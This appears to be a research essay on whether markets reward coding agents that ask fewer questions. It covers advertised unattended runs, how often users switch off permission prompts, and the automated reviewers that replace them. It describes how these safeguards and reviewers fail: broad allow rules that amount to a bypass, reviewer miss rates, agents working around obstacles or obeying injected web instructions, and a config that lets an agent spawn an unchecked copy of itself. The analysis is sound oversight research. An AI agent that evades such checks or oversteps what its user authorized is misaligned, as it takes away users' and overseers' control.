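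Still, a race to the bottom isn't inevitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two firms that can change speed at any time, and finds that racing and pausing can both be stable when the danger is moderate. Patience and faster safety progress favor pausing, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing. In such a market, what firms expect of each other may matter as much as what customers reward.

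### Why the market might reward good questions

Most of an agent's mistakes hurt its own user, and quickly. If an agent guesses which database to use and guesses wrong, the programmer loses an afternoon's work, and an agent that would have asked starts to look attractive. Someone who uses an agent every day also gets far more practice at judging it than a person who buys a car every few years. Akerlof described several ways markets deal with hidden quality, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand gives disappointed customers "a means of retaliation" because they can stop buying, and monthly subscribers can do so within weeks.

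Large customers can learn even from rare failures. A loss that happens once in 1,000 working days is too rare for most individual programmers to learn from, but a company with 1,000 programmers would see about one every day. It could compare agents, demand ones that ask better questions and pay more for them. This is probably the most serious objection to premise 2, because such customers may account for much of a vendor's income.

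Some evidence suggests that business customers care about safety. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits Anthropic's emphasis on safety with helping it win large businesses. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that this emphasis reassures corporate buyers about risk, but suggested that the company's constant talk of danger might be part of the industry's problem with trust. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which the company's safety work makes harder to bear. A general reputation for safety is only loosely connected to whether an agent asks at the right moments, but it gives the vendor something to lose if the agent's failure to ask causes a scandal.

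The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a broader version of this argument in Scientific American. He wrote that makers of household robots have strong economic incentives to respect human values, and gave the example of a robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it doesn't understand the cat's sentimental value. That incentive is strongest if customers blame only the company that made the robot. If they stop trusting household robots in general, careful manufacturers lose sales too, and each has less reason to be careful, which is the problem Akerlof described.

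### Evidence for and against each premise

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Products differ | On identical tasks, some products ask far more often than others | Rates are similar once tasks and settings match |
| 2. Costs are visible, averted harm is not | Users rate an agent lower for asking, even when the question prevented a planted error | Users notice useful questions and rate the agent higher for them |
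| 3. Asking less sells | Customers switch to or pay more for a product that asks less, with price and capability equal | Customers pay for more cautious agents or turn questions back on |
| 4. Vendors copy and train for it | Vendors drop questions after a rival does; training rewards finishing alone and doesn't penalize lucky guesses | Training rewards well-timed questions, and vendors keep them when rivals don't |
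| 5. Nothing corrects it | Warranted questions stay missing after serious losses | Vendors, customers, insurers or courts restore the questions or provide an equally good check |

Some evidence on premise 3 is weaker than it looks. An advertisement about long unattended runs shows what a vendor expects customers to want, not what they end up buying. The popularity of a setting that removes prompts shows that users dislike those prompts, but some of the prompts may not have been worth answering. Both cases require comparing the number of questions agents asked with the harm that occurred when they didn't ask.

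If customers learn from their own losses but not from other people's, the market will select against some questions more than others. Agents will keep asking which design the user prefers, because a wrong guess is obvious and annoys the paying customer. They will ask less before actions whose harm would be rare, delayed or borne by someone else, such as those that could expose customer records. If both kinds of question declined equally, that would suggest that agents were becoming more competent or that users disliked interruptions in general. If questions about outsiders' losses declined least, that would be evidence against the argument from externalities.

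## Hours of unattended work as a selling point

An **unattended run** is a period when an agent works without anyone approving its actions, answering its questions or watching it. Since 2025, AI companies have advertised how long their agents can work more or less alone, and the figures have grown from a few hours to several days. But these figures don't all measure the same thing, and most runs in ordinary use last about a minute.

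### From seven hours to several days

In September 2025, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had worked autonomously for 30 hours while building an entire software application. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the previous figure was seven hours, for Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier. Both figures came from Anthropic. Nolan writes that the 30-hour run had "minimal oversight", so someone may have stepped in occasionally. The same year, Replit, whose product builds apps from a description, advertised up to 200 minutes of autonomous work for its Agent 3.

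In January 2026, Cursor raised the figure to a week. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, though no single agent worked for that long. "Planner" agents created tasks and "worker" agents carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a "judge" agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. People had set the goal, designed these roles, chosen the models and experimented extensively with the prompts.

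Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". A Cursor engineer told Goldman that it was better than anything earlier models could have built, but that they wouldn't delete Chrome for it. Goldman called such systems buggy, incomplete and not ready for production. Simon Willison, who had predicted that someone would build a browser largely with AI by 2029, was very surprised to see "something this capable" so early. These judgments are compatible, since Willison compared the browser with what AI could do before and the engineer also compared it with Chrome. Lin reports how much code the agents wrote but not how many web pages the browser displays correctly, which would be a better measure of success.

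Cursor also had agents move its own product from one interface framework to another. The work took over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automated checks, but Lin says it still needed careful review. A reviewer reading 500 changed lines an hour would need more than 900 hours, so a long run without interruptions may leave people with a lot of work at the end.

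Cursor's choice of model is some evidence for premise 3, that agents sell better when they ask less. Lin preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for long projects because Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier, take shortcuts and hand back control quickly. A developer that wants Cursor's business therefore has a reason to train its model to hand back control less often. But Lin doesn't distinguish stopping to ask a question, which is help-seeking, from stopping with the work half done, which any buyer would want less of.

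The best-known overnight example comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, recalls telling Claude Fable 5 at bedtime "don't stop until I wake up", and says it worked for eight hours and made real progress. Earlier models had stayed on task for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour. This is one customer's anecdote on the vendor's own site, and it leaves out what the task was and how much checking the result needed. The instruction also left no room for the model to ask a question during the night, even if it had good reason to.

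Anthropic has made similar claims for each version of Fable:

- **Fable 5 (June 2026).** Anthropic said at the launch that the model could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude. Stripe, a payments company, reported that it changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, did more than a week of genomics research with "only high-level human input". Amazon, which resells Fable 5, advertised that it "can work for days at a time".
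- **Fable 5.1 (September 2026).** Ramp, a financial software company, said it ran the model for 38 hours on a machine-learning task, as TechSpot reported. In that time the model revisited an earlier conclusion, launched six experiments and wrote recommendations.
- **Fable 5.2 (November 2026).** Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can run ambiguous engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, based on the company's own testing. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company adds that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

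The last of these took the same 30 hours that Anthropic had advertised for Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, but was a far harder task. It was also unusually suitable for an unattended run, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, while most work can't be checked this way.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) shows that a user may still have to find the flaws in a model's work. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked the model to turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course into an engaging website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was childish. The model fixed each problem in minutes but hadn't identified any of them itself.

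In another test, Mollick told the agent to launch a business while taking up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It researched 22 ideas, picked one and began setting up scheduled tasks, but asked before sending public-records requests to local governments. If market pressure first removes questions about effects on outsiders, this one should have disappeared. That it didn't is evidence against the argument, though weak, because it is one question in one test.

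### Selling persistence, speed or good questions

A long run may appeal to buyers because the agent doesn't interrupt them, or because it doesn't lose track of the task. Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that the length of a task an AI system can complete on its own is a "very good indicator" of how intelligent and general it is. On this view, advertising hours of unattended work is mainly a claim about competence. Other advertisements are more clearly about saving the user's attention. In *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, which covers its agent for office work, Anthropic promises that "less of your time goes to checking each step".

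*Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, treats some stops as faults to fix. It says the model sometimes ends a turn early with a list of remaining work, an offer to continue, or a stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Developers who see this can instruct the model to persist and not stop while work remains. Another part of the guide covers agents that ask for unnecessary approvals. An offer to continue gives the user nothing to decide, so removing it is an improvement. But an instruction to persist may also discourage the agent from asking a question that it should ask.

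OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead promotes shorter runs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI also promotes how the model asks questions. Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on consequential decisions.

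This is close to the arrangement that worked best in Wang and colleagues' numerical example, where an agent with other work to do asks early and keeps working. It is also the clearest evidence here against premise 3, since OpenAI evidently expects well-timed questions to attract customers. But the advertised questions seldom hold up the work, so they don't show that customers will accept questions that do.

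### What an hour of agent work measures

Suppose that at 11 p.m. the programmer at the online shop gives an agent a task that would take a person 16 hours, and the agent finishes at 7 a.m. It spends five of those eight hours waiting for tests. During the other three, four subagents work in parallel, for a total of 12 hours of agent work. A vendor could truthfully describe this as 3, 8, 12 or 16 hours of work.

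The 16 hours correspond to METR's **time horizon**. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a horizon of nearly five hours, so it would fail about half of the tasks that take people that long. A user who wants to rely on an agent's unattended work would do better to assign shorter ones.

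An agent's running time is easy to confuse with its time horizon, which is based on how long tasks would take a person. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of how companies use Claude Code, cites METR's finding that the time horizon doubles every seven months, then predicts that agents will be able to run for four hours on one task by the end of 2026. METR's trend can't support this prediction because it doesn't track how long agents run.

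Elapsed time can also hide a lot of human involvement. The newsletter Rift Dispatch describes a two-day job in which Fable 5 reviewed 31 lesson files. The agent first asked which decisions belonged to the user. The transcripts contain 21 messages, and the longest continuous loop lasted 29 minutes, about 1% of the elapsed time.

A model may also run for a long time because it is slow. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on a set of tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and more than four minutes to begin its output. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, concludes that the model suits overnight work better than work with a person involved. Users of a model this slow have a reason to do something else while it runs, so being called back disrupts them more.

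### How long agents run in ordinary use

In Anthropic's autonomy study, the longest Claude Code turns grew to over 45 minutes, but the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Agents may have needed less help because they had become more competent. However, Claude judged whether tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's engineers are not typical users.

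Jellyfish Research has later figures from Claude Code usage records up to about April 2026. The median session lasted one minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94. That last figure is about twice Anthropic's, but the longest runs may not have doubled again in a few months, because Jellyfish studied a different group of users and hadn't separated interactive sessions from automated ones. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people adopted the model, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range.

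Part of that time is waiting. Jellyfish measures run length in *wall minutes*, all the time from the start of a turn to its end, and separately defines *active minutes*, in which the agent showed some activity. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and builds to finish. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish also found that in longer runs that built new features, work on user interfaces and data pipelines was slow mainly because of waiting. Work on login and access systems had the least idle time.

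Jellyfish also found that people were involved for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Some of this difference follows from turn length alone, since a user who spends one minute typing is involved for all of a one-minute turn but only about 1% of a 94-minute one.

The study describes long runs as more productive because the longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as short ones, but long runs seem to produce less per hour. At 0.404 commits per turn, a turn of 94 minutes or more produces at most 0.26 commits an hour. One-minute turns, at 0.020 commits each, would produce 1.2 an hour. Long runs may still save the user's attention, which is what vendors are promising.

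Ramp's 38-hour run was about 24 times as long as the 99.9th percentile in Jellyfish's data, so runs as long as the advertised ones were very rare in that data. The data end before Anthropic released Fable 5, and long runs may have become more common since.

### What prices reward

Developers usually pay for models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. In the tests that O'Shei describes, this came to an average of $26.54 per task. Suppose an agent guesses wrong about which database the user wants and has to repeat a task of that size. The vendor then sells $53.08 of tokens, about twice what it would have sold if the agent had asked first. Charging by the token therefore gives the vendor no direct reason to prevent wasted work.

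Competition can provide that reason, since customers see their bills and can compare products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better results with fewer output tokens.

Vendors have also made long runs much cheaper. An agent rereads its accumulated history at each step, and vendors charge a lower rate for text they have recently processed and stored. Anthropic cut this rate by 75% in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI cut its own from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens in November. Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) called that cut "great news for longer running agentic sessions".

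An agent that takes 100 steps with a 200,000-token history rereads 20 million tokens. This would cost $160 at Fable 5.2's full price, but it costs $4 at the stored-text price of $0.20 per million tokens. The discount can make a pause relatively expensive, because if the stored copy expires while the agent waits for the user's answer, the next step costs at least $1.60 instead of $0.04.

Under a flat subscription, the vendor pays for the computing, so wasted work reduces its profit. A question from the agent that prevents a long run in the wrong direction saves the vendor money as well as the user. Long runs are a problem for such plans because four tasks at $26.54 each would exceed a $100 monthly fee. Anthropic initially included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge for usage after that. OpenAI includes Astra up to a limit and sells credits beyond it.

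Many companies buy subscriptions by the seat, one for each employee who uses the product. A vendor paid this way earns more when more people work with its agent and loses income if the agent replaces them. The vendor therefore has some reason to keep people involved, but not necessarily to have the agent ask them the right questions.

Some vendors of customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves. If the agent asks for help by handing the customer to an employee, the vendor may earn nothing. Suppose an online shop pays $1 per resolved case. A customer asks whether they can still return an item, and the agent has a 70% chance of answering correctly. A wrong answer would cost the shop and the customer $40 between them, while an employee would answer correctly at a cost of $6. The expected loss if the agent answers is 0.3 × $40 = $12, which is more than the cost of using an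 employee, so the agent should hand the case over. But the vendor expects to earn $0.70 if the agent answers and nothing if it doesn't. If the case also counts as resolved when a misinformed customer gives up, the vendor earns $1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

The agent should answer only if it has at least an 85% chance of being right, because the expected loss from a wrong answer is then no more than the $6 an employee costs. A contract could give the vendor the same threshold by charging it about $5.67 for each wrong answer or paying it $0.85 for each handover. Under either arrangement, the shop would have to find out which answers were wrong.

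Payment per resolution therefore discourages handovers to employees, most strongly where wrong answers go unnoticed. The shop can limit this effect by requiring certain cases, such as disputed refunds, to go to an employee. A vendor that annoys the shop's customers may also lose the contract. A researcher could measure how much the pricing matters by comparing how often the same agent hands over similar cases under a per-resolution contract and under a flat fee.

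## How often users switch permission prompts off

Most coding agents already let users turn permission prompts off. Anthropic has published most of the data on how many people do this. Its figures measure different things among different groups of people, and several come from an announcement in which the company argued for replacing the prompts.

### Auto-approval among experienced users

In its February 2026 autonomy study, Anthropic measured how often users let Claude Code run without approving any action themselves. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

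The data cover interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have liked auto-approve from the beginning, and part of the rise may come from lighter users dropping out of the comparison. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default at the time, so some new users may have wanted auto-approve all along but taken a while to find the setting.

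More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests this is because new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, many people who turn off permission prompts still monitor the agent.

An interruption is a weak replacement for a permission prompt, because the user has to notice a bad command before it finishes running. The most common reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. Anthropic says that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction under any setting. Jellyfish Research has Claude Code records from outside Anthropic, but those records don't show whether a user was interrupting or adding information.

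### Five percentages with different denominators

Anthropic released more figures in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most plans. The table also includes the approval rate from Anthropic's earlier engineering post on auto mode.

| What users did | Share | Counted among | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 93% | Prompts | Published March 2026 |
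| Approved a permission prompt | 97% | Prompts | Published August 2026 |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions | Published August 2026 |
| Had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 62% | Users | Published August 2026 |
| Had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active users of the command-line version | June 2026 |

The 25% figure is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. If ten people run 100 sessions, and the busiest one runs 25 of them, all in bypass mode, then a quarter of sessions start in bypass mode even if the other nine people never use it. The 62% figure is a share of users, so someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a command that runs the tests counts as much as someone who uses bypass mode every day.

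As the approval rate rose, refusals fell from 7 prompts in 100 to 3. If people had used allow rules mainly to remove harmless prompts, one would expect the refusal rate to rise, since the remaining prompts would be more doubtful. But the agent probably improved between the two reports, and people's work was changing, either of which could also have affected the approval rate. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%.

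Nearly all of these figures concern coding, where people can test the result and undo many mistakes. Anthropic expects that people may hand over control more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The company also has some data on agents that other businesses build with its models, though about half of that activity is software engineering too. In that data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude judged whether a person was involved and sometimes saw one where there was none, so both figures are probably too high.

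### Why a rule for Python is nearly a bypass

A Claude Code allow rule for Python lets through any command that begins with "python". The programmer at the online shop might add one because the agent keeps asking to run the same harmless script. But a Python program can delete folders, read saved passwords, send files to another computer or start any other command. Under this rule, the agent can write such a program and run it without a prompt. An allow rule for Node, which runs JavaScript programs, has the same effect.

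The rule is still narrower than bypass mode. An agent that needs to delete a folder will often use the ordinary delete command, which still triggers a prompt, so the user keeps some protection against mistakes. The user has much less protection against an agent that looks for a way around an obstacle or follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Anthropic considers rules for Python or Node "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command. Its auto mode ignores such rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the automated reviewer.

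According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command outright and another 43% have a rule for Python, Node or something similar. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of the 49.5% who have written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who writes a rule writes a very broad one, and in the second, about 24% of all users have a broad rule. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

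In an independent analysis in January, the security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It found a rule allowing any Python command in 14.5% of the files and any Node command in 14.4%, so between 14.5% and 28.9% had at least one of the two. Rules for a direct shell could add at most 2.6 percentage points. These shares are well below 48%, but UpGuard counted files rather than people, and a person may have a broad rule in one project and not in another. Growth over the following five months could also explain much of the gap. The sample is unusual too, because developers normally keep these files private.

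Some users may not have known how much they were allowing. In 29% of the files, UpGuard found a rule allowing "find", a search command that can also run another command on every file it finds. In 22.2%, the agent could delete files without asking. Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule that blocked a command.

Some of these rules come from Claude Code's own suggestions. According to UpGuard, when similar actions keep coming up, Claude Code offers to save a rule for them, and that rule may cover every Python script. Users who accept are choosing between a broad rule and more prompts while trying to get on with their work. A narrower rule might have suited them just as well.

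### OpenAI's staff and other outside evidence

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes similar habits among Codex users. Some respond to frequent prompts by switching to Full Access, which removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Others approve commands they don't fully understand. Some write very broad rules, and in OpenAI's internal traffic a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no checks.

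Trębacz and colleagues give no percentages for this, but they show how many prompts manual approval can produce. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. Answering those prompts would take four hours at 20 seconds each. Many of the 720 were ordinary network requests or simple Python scripts.

*Agents on a leash* (2026), an independent April survey by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, suggests more cautious use of agents. Although 37% of respondents used agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025, only 6% said they let agents work for long periods without intervening. Another 15% said they often let agents work autonomously but monitored them closely. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, since a user can start a session in bypass mode and then watch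 it. The survey also included executives, students and researchers, and covered agents from every vendor.

### Trust, fatigue and rush

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, which they call **revealed preference**. By this reasoning, the usage data show that many users would rather have fewer permission prompts. The data don't show why, and the reason affects whether the market selects against agents that ask. Users who turn prompts off because they have come to trust the agent would presumably turn them back on if it started making serious mistakes. Users who turn them off because they are tired or rushed might leave them off even then, but welcome a different check that didn't interrupt them.

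The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. If 3% of proposed actions are unwanted, a user who reads every prompt carefully will still approve 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it checked, which fatigue can't explain. Anthropic's paid testers provide better evidence of inattention, because they missed most of the dangerous commands planted in the test.

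Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people directly. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle requests:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% skimmed them.
- 20.6% approved by default.
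- 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

Some of the survey's results support the trust explanation. 57% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 42.1% sometimes skipped reading the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information.

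The interviews contain clearer examples of fatigue and rush. One person called reading and approving each request "exhausting". Another said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster, and a third said they wouldn't read anything for a task due in three hours. Sometimes the two explanations are hard to separate even in a person's own account. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". That could be a reasonable conclusion from experience or the effect of repetition.

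Salerno and colleagues conclude that vendors shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence that a user wants the same decision made automatically. Their respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. People probably overstate how carefully they read, which would make the evidence of fatigue look weaker than it is.

They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set rules in advance, they set most of them to "ask". Yet people had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

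Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers in August and September. They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots. Of seven kinds of action, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one without close review. The shares ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so people took some account of risk.

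Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the others to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to examine the remaining approval requests less closely.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny for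 six of the seven kinds of action. The survey can't explain these patterns, and the second group is only 65 people. But the patterns are hard to reconcile with the trust explanation, which holds that users relax their checks mainly where they have judged the risk to be low.

Some users also switch prompts off for a third reason, because the agent is running somewhere it can do little damage. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Someone who runs an agent in bypass mode inside a disposable virtual machine doesn't need to trust it much or be tired of prompts. Anthropic's 25% figure doesn't distinguish these sessions from sessions on a laptop full of company files, so it is a poor measure of recklessness.

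The adoption of alternatives to permission prompts suggests that many of the people who bypass prompts object to the interruptions more than to the checking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting actions run freely inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. At OpenAI, sessions with an automated reviewer soon accounted for most of the computing that staff used through the Codex desktop app. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. Company policy may explain part of this adoption, and the accounts of OpenAI and Gusto both come from vendors promoting the alternatives.

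### Users refuse plans far more often than prompts

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that users have views about the decisions in a plan. A plan describes what the agent will build, and the user often has relevant information that the agent lacks. A permission prompt shows a command that may be one of dozens, usually harmless and often hard to interpret.

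The division of work between people and agents fits this explanation. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts concern execution decisions, which users mostly leave to the agent.

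The gap doesn't measure attention exactly, though. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, since a plan contains more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan may also be the normal way to ask for a revision, and people who use plan mode may be more careful than average. To measure attention, a researcher would have to plant comparable errors in plans and in permission prompts and count how many errors users caught in each.

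Wu and colleagues' survey is consistent with the plan figures. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. When instructions are ambiguous, 57% said an agent should pause, and 65% said it should pause for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers who had stepped in over misunderstandings were more likely than those who had not to want a pause for ambiguous instructions (66% against 40%).

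It is easy to say yes to more pauses in a survey, and some of these developers might find them annoying in practice. But nothing in their answers suggests that people who are tired of permission prompts are equally tired of clarifying questions. The popularity of bypass mode is therefore evidence for premise 3, that agents sell better when they ask less, only as it applies to permission prompts. A vendor that removed clarifying questions too on that basis would be removing stops that over half of these developers say they want.

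## Automated reviewers that answer in the user's place

If users object to the interruptions more than to the checking, a vendor can keep the check without asking users to do it. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released an **automated reviewer**, a second AI model that does the checking instead. Anthropic's is part of Claude Code's auto mode, and OpenAI's is called Auto-review. If these reviewers protect people at least as well as the permission prompts they replace, the decline of those prompts isn't evidence that the market selects against warranted questions.

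### What auto mode reviews

Suppose the agent at the online shop is running in auto mode. It can read files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, apart from a few protected ones, because the programmer can undo those edits through version control. Commands that match a narrow allow rule, such as one for running the tests, also skip review. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

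The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, since a file or web page could contain text meant to influence the decision. Without those results, if the agent asks to delete job 4127, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a list of the user's jobs or the agent made it up.

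The reviewer then judges whether the action belongs to a blocked category and, if so, whether the user authorized it. Anthropic lists dozens of blocked categories, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing a live database's structure and interfering with other people's jobs on a shared cluster. Authorization has to be specific. A user who wants the agent to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, has to name the branch, not just write "you can force-push". Users can also add restrictions, such as "don't push", which make the reviewer block actions it would normally allow. The reviewer can lose these instructions when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

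When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The user gets a notification and can approve the action later. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts until the user approves one.

Some runs have no user to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached the limit on refusals. By September, according to Anthropic's documentation, the refused action didn't run but the agent kept working. In November, Anthropic added a setting for ordinary terminal sessions that refuses any action that would otherwise wait on a permission prompt. Both changes prevent a long run from stalling overnight, but they also remove occasions when someone would have learned that the agent kept trying things it shouldn't.

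### What Auto-review reviews

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer handles only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, for example to reach the network, edit files outside it or open a new website. These requests would otherwise have gone to the user, so turning Auto-review on doesn't expand what the agent can reach. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

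OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's, it sees the results of the agent's tools. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It could check whether job 4127 appeared in a list of the user's jobs, but it also reads text that strangers may have written.

After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50, Codex ends the turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but this covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again.

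### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

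The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode refused 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode's rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who click fastest also reach their fiftieth prompt soonest.

Auto mode refused 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate by only about half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

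In the shop example, a check that catches 89% of harmful commands is worth running on a command with an expected loss of $2.00 if the check costs less than $1.78. An automated reviewer uses only a little computing and adds a short delay, so it is worth using even where prompting the inattentive programmer was not.

The artificial workspace could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a programmer reviewing a command that would run on their live database. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

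The testers also lacked a human reviewer's main advantage, which is knowing the project, because the workspace was unfamiliar to them. A programmer at the shop might know that a folder called "tmp2" holds the only copy of last year's orders. The testers didn't need that kind of knowledge to recognize a clearly dangerous command. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but much weaker evidence about whether people or models judge better when the danger depends on facts that the command doesn't show.

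### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer's false alarms also matter, because one that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic reported that the reviewer in the March version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted.

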